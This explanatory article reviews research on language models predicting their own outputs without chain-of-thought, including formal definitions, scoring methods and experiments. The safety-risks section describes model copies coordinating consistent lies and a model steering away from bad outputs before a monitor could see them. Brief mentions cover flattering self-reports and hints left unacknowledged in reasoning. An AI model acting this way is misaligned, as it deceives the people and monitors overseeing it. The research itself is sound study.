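# Language models predicting their own outputs without chain-of-thought

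## How a model is asked about its own next output

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network that responds to a prompt by continuing the text. An experimenter can also ask the model about a response it has not produced, for example what its first word would be, or which of two options it would pick. The model's answer is called a self-prediction. The experimenter can easily check it by giving the model the original prompt and looking at the response. Since 2024, a small number of papers have studied self-prediction when the model must answer without first writing out a draft of the response.

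Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Looking Inward*. One prompt, called the object-level prompt, asks the model to complete a sentence that begins "Near the summits of Mount", and the model would continue with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the experimenter asks the model what the second character of its response would be if it had received that prompt. This is called the hypothetical question. The right answer is "u", and the model has to produce it without having written "Fuji" anywhere.

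### How a model produces text

Language models read and write text in tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary of words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A common word is usually one token, and a rare name may be several. The network receives each token as a number and does not receive the letters inside it, so it can learn about spelling only indirectly. This makes a question such as "what is the second character?" harder for a model than for a person.

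To extend a text by one token, the network runs once through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer transforms lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. One such run is called a forward pass, and it yields probabilities for the next token only. A longer response requires repeating three steps, described in the lecture notes *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024): choosing a token using the probabilities, appending it to the text, and running the network again on the longer text.

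A model's next-token policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, given the text so far. It is usually written π(a|s), where s (for "state") is the text so far and a (for "action") is the next token. The terms come from reinforcement learning, and *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) applies them to self-prediction. For example, if s is the sentence about the mountain and each mountain's name is a single token, the model might give "Fuji" a probability of 0.7, "Everest" 0.2 and "Kilimanjaro" 0.1 (invented figures). In principle, the same text always yields the same probabilities, and chance is involved only when a program picks one token.

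A setting called temperature governs that pick. At temperature 0 the program takes the likeliest token every time, so the model always continues with "Fuji". At temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and "Fuji" comes up in about seven runs out of ten. More generally, a temperature T above 0 raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they again add up to 1:

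π_T(a|s) = π(a|s)^(1/T) / Σ_b π(b|s)^(1/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens b. At T = 0.5, for instance, the probability of "Fuji" rises from 0.7 to about 0.91. Temperature also affects what counts as a correct self-prediction. At temperature 0, the hypothetical question has a single right answer, "u". At temperature 1, the second character is "u" in 70% of runs, "v" in 20% and "i" in 10%, and a perfect prediction would have to reflect that distribution.

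The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the many numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. Training sets these parameters. A lecture from Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025) describes models as learning by guessing the next word. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with the responses that the trainers want. It changes the parameters and therefore the policy.

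Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour. They first recorded its responses to object-level prompts, then trained it on about 30,000 hypothetical questions paired with answers that matched its recorded behaviour. This raised its accuracy on kinds of prompts that they had kept out of the training. Fine-tuning a model to predict itself also shifts its behaviour slightly, so researchers have to check the predictions against the responses of the fine-tuned model rather than the original one.

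Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, either visibly or in a hidden scratchpad. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the model can work through a problem in steps, using what it has already written. This makes the question about the second character nearly trivial, because the model can write "Fuji" and read off the "u". Binder et al. and Naphade et al. both forbid chain-of-thought, with prompts that tell the model to answer immediately, without thinking. Naphade et al. do this so that the model cannot write out its response and inspect it.

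### One context for the response, another for the prediction

A model's context is the text available to it during a forward pass. Two conversations with the same model share the parameters, but neither affects the other unless the developer has added a memory feature. The experiments rely on this separation. In one context, the model receives only the object-level prompt and responds, at temperature 0 in the main experiments of Binder and colleagues. The researchers then extract a property of that response, such as its second character. In the other context, the model receives the hypothetical question, which quotes the object-level prompt in full, and predicts the property. The model's accuracy is the share of its predictions that match the extracted properties.

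If both halves shared a context, the score would mean much less. The model could copy the second letter from a "Fuji" it had already written, or choose a mountain to fit a "u" it had already predicted. Evidence from a related kind of test suggests that the separation matters. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about how they intended to act and then observed them on four behavioural tasks. When questionnaire and task shared a conversation, stated intentions toward specific actions matched behaviour about as well as they do in humans. Across separate conversations, the match collapsed for behaviour that was sensitive to context. Although the questionnaires asked about general tendencies rather than particular outputs, the result is also a reason to keep the two halves of this test in separate contexts.

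Some of Binder and colleagues' prompts begin with "Suppose you were asked the following", while others state that the model was asked the question previously, although the context contains no earlier exchange. The prompts also specify the form of the answer, for example with the instruction that if the response had been "abc", the model should reply with "b".

A simpler question would be what the model's whole response would be. Binder and colleagues avoid it in their main tests because a model could get it right by ignoring everything before the quoted prompt and just responding to that prompt as usual. Asking for a property blocks this shortcut, since "u" is the wrong way to complete a sentence about a mountain and "Fuji" is the wrong answer to the hypothetical question. The properties in their experiments include the first, second or third character or word of a response, whether it starts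 with a vowel, and a few that depend on the type of prompt. Their examples include these:

| Object-level prompt | Model's response | Property to predict | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the sentence "Early in 1931, the" | Kingdom of Nejd | Second character | i |
| Complete the next number: 1, 4, 6 | 2 | Even or odd | even |
| Multiple-choice question on the source of oxygen in photosynthesis | A | Whether the answer is B or D | no |
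| A company can increase its prices: A, do this, or B, unnecessary | A | Whether the answer is the more wealth-seeking one | yes |

The score measures whether the prediction matches the model's own response, regardless of whether that response is good. In the number sequence, few people would continue 1, 4, 6 with 2, but the model does, so "even" is the correct prediction.

The Mount Fuji sentence would be a weak test. Many models would complete it with "Fuji", so a model could get the "u" from general knowledge, without knowing anything particular to itself. Binder and colleagues used the example to illustrate a conjecture about what happens inside the network. For the experiments, they chose prompts to which different models respond differently.

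A model may also refuse a hypothetical question, replying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said, or it may give a whole word when asked for one character. Binder and colleagues drop a prompt if the model failed to respond properly to the object-level version, since there is then nothing to predict, but they count a refusal to answer the hypothetical question as an error. Models without special training refused about half of the hypothetical questions, so their low scores reflect refusals as well as an inability to predict. After fine-tuning, the models mostly stopped refusing.

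### Why ask, when one could run the model

Self-prediction is a poor way to find out what a model will do. Binder and colleagues concede that one could simply run the model on the prompt. That takes no more compute than asking for a prediction, and the result cannot be wrong.

Self-prediction is of interest because the answers can be checked. Nobody can check a model's answers to the most consequential questions people ask it about itself: what its goals are, how it would act in a situation that no one can stage, and whether it has experiences that matter morally. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Ethan Perez and Robert Long argued that current models' statements about their inner states are unreliable for many reasons. They proposed training models on questions about themselves with known answers, in the hope that accuracy would carry over to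 questions without known answers. Self-prediction supplies an almost unlimited number of questions for such training.

If a model reliably gets the second character of its next output right, its statements about itself can track a fact about itself. This is far from showing that it can accurately report its goals or experiences. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that models might predict their behaviour in concrete cases but still be unable to describe their general objectives. Failure is also ambiguous, since a model might predict its output correctly but get the spelling wrong. The weakest part of the research programme is the inference from questions researchers can check to questions they cannot, and character-counting experiments alone will not settle whether that inference holds.

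Developers already collect statements of the harder kind. Anthropic interviews its models about their own circumstances, and reports that the concern Claude Opus 5 expresses most often is about the integrity of its own self-reports. The model often says that it cannot introspect reliably, but that is also a self-report, so checking it requires evidence from outside the interview. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort, 2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did on nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool, and found almost no correlation (r = 0.04). Blandfort concludes that such answers mostly express a theory of how AI assistants in general behave, with a flattering bias.

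Self-prediction could pose safety risks if models become better at it. Binder and colleagues point out that two copies of one model might tell consistent lies by each predicting what the other would say. Naphade and colleagues add that a model able to foresee an undesirable output could avoid it before its chain-of-thought showed anything a monitor could catch. When Binder and colleagues tested whether their fine-tuned models had become better at coordinating with copies of themselves, they saw no clear improvement.

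### What self-prediction is not

Papers on self-prediction often call it introspection, which is a broad term. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Binder and colleagues use it only for a model's special access to facts about its own behaviour, and leave out emotions and self-awareness. Even with this narrower definition, self-prediction is easy to confuse with three other abilities that researchers also test.

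A model's confidence that its answer is true is different from a prediction of what it will answer. If a model puts a 90% chance on its figure for the height of Mount Fuji being right, that estimate is checked against the mountain's actual height. A self-prediction is checked against the model's own response, so it could be correct even if the height the model gives is wrong.

Another is explaining a past answer. The answer is already in the text, and the model is asked what caused it, which running the model again does not reveal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in prompts. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour, and help more than explanations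 written by a different model.

A model may be able to detect a change someone has made to its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations as it ran, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The task doesn't involve predicting an output, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that four open-weight models often reported an injection when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them toward a concept, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual in general rather than injections specifically. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran such experiments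 on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy".

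## Defining self-prediction as a property of the policy

"Introspection" is too broad a word to measure, so Naphade and colleagues define it relative to a particular thing the model has to predict. They call a model f-introspective if it can, with high accuracy, directly compute

f(π(a|s), s)

Here π(a|s) is the next-token policy after the text s, and f is what the paper calls an operator, a rule that takes the policy and the text and returns the property to predict. In the paper's example, that property is the second word of the model's output.

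Since f can be any rule, skill at predicting one property need not carry over to another. A model may be f-introspective for the second word of its response but bad at predicting the response's length. Blandfort found that self-prediction training barely improved how well Llama and Qwen models described their own general dispositions. Agreement between description and behaviour rose from 0.18 to 0.19 for the Llama model and from 0.13 to 0.20 for the Qwen model.

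To see how the formula works, suppose that s is the prompt "Name a drink in two words", that each word is a single token, and that a model has these (invented) probabilities:

| First word | Probability | What follows it |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.40 | chocolate (0.6) or tea (0.4) |
| green | 0.35 | tea (1.0) |
| iced | 0.25 | tea (0.5) or coffee (0.5) |

At temperature 0, the model picks "hot" and then "chocolate". When asked what its second word would be, the model succeeds if it immediately answers "chocolate".

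The example also shows a small error in the formula. Read literally, π(a|s) contains only the probabilities for the first word (0.40, 0.35 and 0.25). No rule can compute "chocolate" from those three numbers, because the second word also depends on what the model does after writing "hot". So f must take the whole policy π, which covers every possible text, as input, and the formula should read f(π, s). Naphade and colleagues write it that way when they discuss particular operators.

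Temperature matters too. At temperature 1 the second word is random, and its probabilities come from adding up the routes that lead to it:

P(second word is w | s) = Σ_v π(v|s) · π(w|s, v)

The sum runs over all first words v. It gives 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.635 for "tea", 0.24 for "chocolate" and 0.125 for "coffee". So the most likely second word is "tea", even though the response at temperature 0 is "hot chocolate". "The second word of the output" can refer to either of these two properties, and a definition has to specify which one. The prompts in Naphade and colleagues' benchmark specify it by asking about the answer the model would give at temperature 0.

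### Three operators

Naphade and colleagues describe three families of properties. For the near future they use an expected value:

f_short,K(π, s) = E[ g(s, a₁ … a_K) ]

The tokens a₁ to a_K are a continuation drawn from the policy, and g assigns each continuation a number, such as a toxicity score. The operator averages that number over all continuations of K tokens, weighted by their probability. It can't return a word, but it can return a word's probability. For example, if g is 1 whenever the second word is "tea" and 0 otherwise, then with K = 2 the operator returns 0.635. A model able to compute such values could predict that it was about to break a rule within the next K tokens and avoid doing so.

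Some properties only show over a long text, such as a chatbot gradually drifting out of its assigned persona. For these they take a limit:

f_long(π, s) = lim_{K→∞} E[ g_K(s, a₁ … a_K) ]

The measure g_K can change with the length K. For instance, it might be the share of polite sentences in the first K tokens. The limit doesn't always exist. If a model alternated between polite and rude stretches, each ten times as long as the one before, the share would keep swinging between about 9% and 91%. In practice, Naphade and colleagues replace infinity with a large finite length, which turns the long-term operator into the short-term one with a bigger K. They test it with ethical dilemmas that have two options. Without reasoning in writing, the model must estimate how likely it would be to choose each option if it did reason in writing first.

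The inverse operator goes from output back to input:

f_inv(π, s) = argmax_z π(τ | z, s)

Here τ is an output that the model has already produced, and z ranges over a set of candidate inputs, such as hidden instructions. The operator returns the candidate that gives τ the highest probability. If the output is "green tea", the prompt "Name a drink in two words" gives it a probability of 0.35, and "Name a hot drink in two words" might give it 0.20, so the operator returns the first prompt. But if users send the second prompt ten times as often as the first, the second is more likely to be the one that was used, because 10 × 0.20 is more than 0.35. The formula leaves out how common each input is, which doesn't matter when a test picks the input at random from the candidates. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the model sees one of its own responses and must identify which of several paraphrased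 questions led to it.

Only the short-term and long-term operators are self-prediction in the ordinary sense, because only they describe output that the model has not yet produced. The abilities that the benchmark tests may well be separate, since no model came first on all of its tasks.

### The policy and the parameters

All these properties depend only on what the model would write. To cover properties that also depend on the model's internals, Naphade and colleagues add the network's parameters, θ, as an input to f. A model is (f, θ)-introspective if it can accurately compute f(θ, π(a|s), s). They call this mechanistic introspection, to distinguish it from policy introspection, which leaves out θ.

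Policy introspection is a special case, since a rule that receives the parameters need not use them. The reverse does not hold, because networks with different parameters can have exactly the same policy. Swapping two units within a layer, together with all their connections, changes the parameters but leaves every output the same. The question "Which unit responds to the word 'tea'?" then has a different answer in each network, so nobody could work it out from the policy alone.

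In an appendix they divide mechanistic introspection further. Activation introspection concerns what is happening inside the network as it processes s, such as whether a certain circuit is engaged:

f_act(θ, π, s) = f(activations(θ, s), π(a|s))

Weight introspection concerns standing facts about how the parameters shape the computation:

f_wt(θ, π, s) = f(θ, π(a|s))

They liken it to a person knowing "I am bad at names". They tested neither kind. Lindsey's experiments with injected concepts would count as activation introspection, but Lindsey sets a stricter standard, under which the model must in some way recognise its internal state before putting it into words. Translating a state directly into language, as when an impulse to say "love" comes out as the word "love", does not count. The definition of policy introspection has no such requirement and includes any "direct" process that yields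 the right value.

### One policy at two texts

A hypothetical question quotes s, so it is a longer text than s itself. Call it q_f(s), and write A(t) for the response the model gives to any text t at temperature 0. A self-prediction is correct when

A(q_f(s)) = f(π, s)

The same policy determines both the prediction and the response being predicted, but it does so after two different texts. In the drink example, q_f(s) would be "Suppose you were asked to name a drink in two words. What would your second word be?" Suppose that after this text the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, "tea" 0.3 and "hot" 0.2. It answers "chocolate", which matches the second word of its response to s, "hot chocolate". Now suppose that further training makes "green" more likely than "hot" as the first word after s. The model's response to s becomes "green tea", and the prediction "chocolate" is wrong,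 although the model's response to the hypothetical question hasn't changed.

Ordinary training does not guarantee that a model's descriptions of its behavior match that behavior. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) point out that developers typically train models to respond well to each prompt separately. In one experiment, they trained a model to produce sequences of flips from 100 named coins, each with its own bias. The model also learned to state the bias for half of the coins, but saw only flips for the rest. It could imitate those remaining coins, but the biases it stated for them fitted its own flips worse than the same average figure for every coin would have (R² = −0.23).

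Their remedy was to train on the match itself. They sample a behaviour y from the object-level prompt x and, separately, a description y_meta from a question x_meta about that behaviour, and minimise

L(x, x_meta) = −E[ φ(y_meta, y; x_meta, x) ]

The function φ is high when the description predicts the behaviour. For the coins, φ is the log-probability of the sampled flips under the stated bias. Because φ can be any score, the definition is more general than an equation between two words, since it allows a description to be partly right and both the description and the behaviour to be random. After the model was trained on 40 of the coins for which it had seen only flips, its stated biases fitted its flips much better (R² = 0.65).

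A model's descriptions of itself can be made to match its behaviour by changing either one. In the coin experiment, Pres and colleagues changed only the descriptions. In another experiment they changed the behaviour, so that the model followed its stated rules for refusing requests more closely, and its failure rate on a test with harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. This is useful for safety, but a model can come to match its descriptions this way without learning anything about itself. Researchers who want to use a matching score as evidence of self-knowledge therefore have to check whether the descriptions or the behaviour changed.

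Behaviour can also become so dull that it is easy to predict. *Position* (Pres, Li et al., 2026), which argues for training models to be consistent in general, warns of models that settle into overly cautious behaviour that can never contradict itself. A model that responds "no" to everything, including questions about itself, satisfies the equation for any property whose correct value is "no". The paper proposes combining consistency training with the usual training for good responses.

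### Properties that are too easy

Even when a model's responses vary, the property f may not. If f is "yes if the response is shorter than a million words", its value is "yes" for practically every prompt, so a model that has learned to say "yes" is f-introspective. The formula also lets f depend on the prompt s alone. For example, f could be the number of words in the prompt, and any model that can count words would be f-introspective. The second digit of the model's answer to 9 × 4 is a slightly better candidate because it depends on the policy, but nearly all capable models give the same answer.

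Binder and colleagues use the multiplication example to explain why they define introspection differently. They don't count reporting a fact as introspection if a stronger model with the same training data would report it too. This definition excludes all three easy properties, but it makes introspection depend on what some other model can do.

Another formal account handles constant properties by measuring correlation. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compare a model's probabilities with its answers to questions on the same material. For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ in one grammatical feature, the model's direct preference is

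ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They then ask the model which sentence is better, 1 or 2. ΔMeta is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, averaged over both orders of presentation. If a model can introspect, its ΔMeta should correlate with its ΔDirect across sentence pairs. A preference that never varies cannot correlate with anything, so the model gets no credit for it. The method's weakness as a test of self-prediction is that its questions are about which sentence is better English, not which one the model would be more likely to write. A model could use the grammatical rule to answer correctly and still give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability.

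When f is the identity property, which returns the whole response, the equation becomes A(q(s)) = A(s). A model can satisfy it by responding to the quoted prompt as usual, which is the shortcut that Binder and colleagues wanted to block. Under the definition of Naphade and colleagues, however, the shortcut counts as success, since the model has computed the right value and written nothing beforehand. The definition doesn't require the model to treat the question as one about itself, which is why the shortcut may seem like cheating. Naphade and colleagues' benchmark comes close to this case when the task is to predict the first word of a response, because the model need only begin its usual answer in the format that the prompt prescribes.

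An older definition is built on the identity property. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, call a model hypothetically consistent if

g(p) ~ g(p′(p))

Here p is a prompt, p′(p) is the same prompt inside a phrase such as "my next five words would be", g is the model's output at temperature 0, and ~ means that two texts are interchangeable in meaning. They require the equivalence to hold for every prompt and every such phrase. They concede that no model is likely to meet this requirement, and measure how often the equivalence holds.

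Their test uses multiple choice to block the shortcut of simply continuing the text. The model is given five continuations of a text and must answer with the letter of its own. Three of the others are by other models, and one is from the original source. The three smaller GPT-3 models they tested did no better than the 20% expected from guessing, and the largest scored between 26% and 31% on passages from Wikipedia.

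Asking for the second letter of the response makes the task harder in a useful way, because the model has to work out its response and then do something else with it. Researchers disagree about whether that amounts to introspection. Singh and colleagues accept that a model that works out its response internally has used something an outsider lacks, but they also require "second-order computation", in which the model represents facts about its own internal states. They compare this to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain a description of the values in its memory and act on it, in addition to using the values as any program does. A model that ran through its likely response and read off the "u" in "Fuji" would be f-introspective even if it never represented the fact that the response was its own.

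### A question with no correct answer

So far, s and the question about s have been different texts, but a question can also be about its own answer, such as "Is your answer to this question 'no'?" If the model may only say "yes" or "no", it can't answer correctly, because saying "no" makes "yes" the correct answer and saying "yes" makes "no" the correct answer. In terms of the equation, s and q_f(s) are now the same text, and f swaps "yes" and "no". A correct answer would have to be one that f leaves unchanged, and there isn't one. Any model limited to these two answers would fail, so failing this question gives us no information about the model.

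Allowing a refusal as a third answer does not help. None of the three options is correct for the question "Is your answer to this question 'no' or a refusal?", since answering "yes" would be false, and answering "no" or refusing would make "yes" correct. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* fits puzzles of this kind into one scheme. Each applies a sentence to itself and then changes the verdict by a rule that turns every verdict into a different one. In the version with three verdicts, "true" becomes "false", while "false" and "meaningless" both become "true".

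The question "Is your answer to this question 'yes'?" has the opposite defect. Both "yes" and "no" are correct, so every model that answers in the required form passes.

Suppose the model is sampled at temperature 1 and answers "no" to the original question with probability p. "My answer is 'no'" is then true in a share p of runs, so a model whose predictions match its behaviour in aggregate should say "yes" with probability p. It actually says "yes" with probability 1 − p, which equals p only when p is one half. A model that answers "yes" and "no" equally often therefore satisfies the equation between distributions, even though every answer is wrong. Scoring predictions by comparing frequencies across separate runs can miss these errors.

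These puzzles do not make self-prediction impossible in general. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, build a formal account of it on a classic result about computer programs, Kleene's second recursion theorem. Take any procedure that turns each program into some program and always finishes. The theorem guarantees that at least one program e behaves exactly like the program the procedure makes of it:

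φ_e ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φ_e is what program e computes, and ≃ means that two programs give the same results. Suppose the procedure turns a program x into one that simulates x for at most T steps. The theorem then implies that some program runs by simulating itself for at most T steps. Zhang and colleagues need the limit T to make sure the simulation ends. Without it, the program would simulate itself simulating itself, and so on forever.

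This account excludes the easy cases because the program must run a model of itself, so a constant answer that happens to be right doesn't count. It is also much harder to apply, because the theorem proves that a self-simulating program exists but doesn't show whether any given language model is one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models show only "quasi-introspection", and list the models' incomplete access to themselves and limited depth of computation among the likely obstacles.

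Experimenters can take a simpler precaution and use an object-level prompt that is complete in itself and never refers to the question about it. The two texts then stay distinct, and the equation always has a definite right-hand side.

### What "high accuracy" and "directly" leave open

A model's self-prediction accuracy depends on the set of prompts and the scoring rule. If 80% of the model's responses to a set of prompts begin with a consonant, it can score 80% by always predicting a consonant. Accuracy can also vary with the wording of the hypothetical question, so Chen and colleagues averaged over four phrasings.

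A repaired definition would therefore have to name more than f. Let D be a collection of object-level prompts, and let S be a score for how well the model's answer fits the true value. The model is f-introspective on D if

average over s in D of S( π(·|q_f(s)), f(π, s) ) ≥ c

with the average also taken over several wordings of the question. The threshold c must lie clearly above the best score that a fixed answer could earn. That excludes constant properties, for which a fixed answer is already perfect. To exclude word counts and multiplication, f(π, s) must also differ between models of similar ability. The prompt and the question about it go in separate contexts, and no prompt in D may refer to the question.

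"Directly" is harder to make precise. Naphade and colleagues also refer to "latent" computation, and in their experiments both words mean only that the model may not write out its reasoning. A model under that restriction can still recite something it has learned about itself, such as that it tends to open with "Sure". Other definitions address how the model reaches its prediction by comparing the model with outsiders. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) requires the process to be more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. The "lightweight" definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) does not include this condition.

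Researchers can also look for the route inside the network. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use "introspection" only for reports that are both faithful (accurate) and grounded (produced by the process they describe). They take a shared cause of the report and the behaviour inside the network as evidence of grounding. This seems to me the most promising reading of "directly", because it makes a claim about the model's computation that an experiment could refute.

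They tested it on Qwen3 models that they had trained to make choices for fictitious characters. Each character had hidden numerical preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise and the price of a washing machine. The training data contained examples of choices but no statements of the preferences. Early in training, the largest model's choices already followed the hidden preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated preferences correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

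Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair made choices equally well, but only one reported on itself accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.08, where 1 means identical. So accurate reports do seem to rely more on the parts of the model that make the choices, although the overlap is far from complete. These models stated a character's preferences, which is a different task from predicting the second word of a response. A test of grounding for self-prediction would have to compare the computation at s with the computation at q_f(s) in the same way.

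## What counts as an accurate prediction of a random output

At any temperature above 0, the same prompt can lead to many different responses, so the experimenter has to decide whether the model should predict the most likely response, the response from one particular run, or the whole distribution of responses. The choice matters because a model with a perfect estimate of its own distribution can still get a mediocre score when it has to predict a single run.

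### The cat, the bear and the bat

Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that names an animal, responding "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of both "cat" and "bat" is "a", so the second character is "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. Suppose the model has access to these probabilities, and an experimenter asks it for the second character of its response.

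If the experimenter checks the answer against one random response, the model does best by always answering "a", which is right 70% of the time. But it might instead answer the way it names animals, with "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. The prediction and the response are then two independent draws, and they match with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

The model has lost 12 points, although its predictions mirror its behaviour exactly.

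More generally, if a property has the value v with probability p(v), and the model predicts v with probability q(v), its expected accuracy is

Σ_v p(v) · q(v)

This is a weighted average of the probabilities p(v), so it can't exceed the largest of them. A model reaches that maximum by always predicting the most likely value. When q equals p, the formula gives the sum of the squared probabilities. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that rewarding this sum during training pushes a model to concentrate on fewer outcomes. Training a model to match random draws is therefore risky.

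Binder and colleagues would call the model that answers "a" 70% of the time perfectly calibrated, but the model that always answers "a" scores higher on a simple count of matches. Neither model is making a mistake, so the question has to specify whether it is about the most likely character or the distribution.

A question about the distribution must also specify the temperature. If each animal's name is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of "a" from 70% to about 80%. A model can't be expected to identify the setting. In an exchange quoted in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Gemini replied that it had no specific sampling temperature.

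### Measuring the error

The table shows how three models would score on the question about the second character. Each model answers "a" or "e", and they differ only in how often they answer "a". Higher is better in the first two rows, and lower is better in the last two.

| Measure | Always "a" | "a" 70% of the time | "a" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the temperature-0 response ("cat") | 100% | 70% | 90% |
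| Match with one random response | 70% | 58% | 66% |
| Mean absolute difference in probability | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | infinite | 0 | 0.15 |

Exact match at temperature 0 is the simplest measure, since it takes one response and one prediction per prompt. Naphade and colleagues use it to score predictions of a word in the response, ignoring capitalisation and punctuation. It gives no credit for near misses and doesn't account for how probable the top response is. If a model is split 51 to 49 between "cat" and "bear", predicting "e" as the second letter is an understandable error, but it scores the same as it would if the split were 99 to 1.

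Binder and colleagues measure calibration by mean absolute deviation. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sample 20 responses and 20 predictions at temperature 1. They calculate how often each property value, such as "a", occurs among the responses, and sort these frequencies into bins. Within each bin, they compare the average frequency with the average share of predictions that named the value, then average the differences over all bins.

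Binning can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the second character of the output is "a" 70% of the time for each of two prompts, and the model predicts "a" 50% of the time for one and 90% for the other. If both prompts fall into the same bin, the average prediction is 70% and the measured error is zero.

Small samples, by contrast, make good predictions look bad. In 20 draws from an exact 70/30 distribution, the observed frequency is off by about 8 percentage points on average. Arabi and colleagues measure error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. To correct for sample size, they calculate the error that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws and subtract it from the measured error.

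Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence treats a confident mistake as worse than a mild one. For true probabilities p and predicted probabilities q, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

With 70% and 30% as the truth and 90% and 10% as the prediction, this gives

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ −0.18 + 0.33 = 0.15 nats

(A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.) Swapping truth and prediction gives a different value, about 0.12. If the model gives zero probability to something that does happen, the divergence is infinite, and a single such case makes the average over all prompts infinite too. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which tests forecasts of people's survey answers, avoids a related problem by mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into every forecast. In the animal example, this would reduce the penalty for always answering "a" from infinity to about 0.98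 nats.

The same work uses "strictly proper" scores, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true distribution. Such scores may resolve the dilemma with the animals. The experimenter can ask the model for the probability of "a" and give it a penalty of −ln of the probability it assigned to the character that comes up. If the true probability is 70%, a model that states 70% gets an average penalty of 0.61 nats, and one that states 90% gets 0.76. The difference is the KL divergence between the true and stated distributions, but the experimenter needs only one response per prompt, provided there are many prompts.

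### Correlation and the noise ceiling

Some questions are about how often a model does something across many situations, rather than how it responds to one prompt. For example, Blandfort asks models how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, separately for each subject in a multiple-choice test. The main measure is the correlation between predicted and actual rates, so a model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, which leaves the correlation undefined. Blandfort scores such constant predictions as zero.

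The measured rates come from a limited number of runs, so they contain random error. Even predictions that matched the true rates exactly would not correlate perfectly with the measured ones, and the correlation they would reach is called the noise ceiling. If the true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 10 points, then half the variance in the measured rates is noise and the ceiling is √0.5, or about 0.71. A correlation of 0.5 would be about 70% of that ceiling.

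Blandfort simulates repeated measurements to estimate the ceiling that measurement noise places on the correlation, and drops cases in which the behaviour is too noisy or too constant to rank. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. The median share of the ceiling was 0.27, so measurement noise explains little of the shortfall.

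Correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. If the true rates are 60%, 70% and 80%, predictions of 10%, 20% and 30% correlate with them perfectly. Blandfort therefore also reports the average signed error. Models given only a description of the situation underestimated the rates by 19 percentage points on average, and by 42 points on the PropensityBench benchmark.

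### When 50% is a good score

Binder and colleagues compare each score with the most-common-answer baseline, the score a model would get by always giving the most frequent answer, and count a model as failing if it doesn't beat that baseline. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, predicting "even" or "odd" with 50% accuracy is worthless, since a coin toss would do as well. But if the most common first word opens only 5% of the model's stories, predicting the first word with 50% accuracy is impressive.

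An average over several properties doesn't show which ones a model predicts better than the baseline. After self-prediction training, GPT-4o had an average accuracy of 49.4%, but it beat the baseline on some properties and not on others, such as the third word of its response.

One task in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) asks a model whether a given change to a prompt would change its answer. If only 5% of the changes do, always predicting "no" is right 95% of the time. The paper therefore subtracts the score of a dummy predictor from the model's score and calls the remainder skill. The dummy predictor ignores the particular example and always gives the most common answer for yes-or-no questions, or the average rate for rates.

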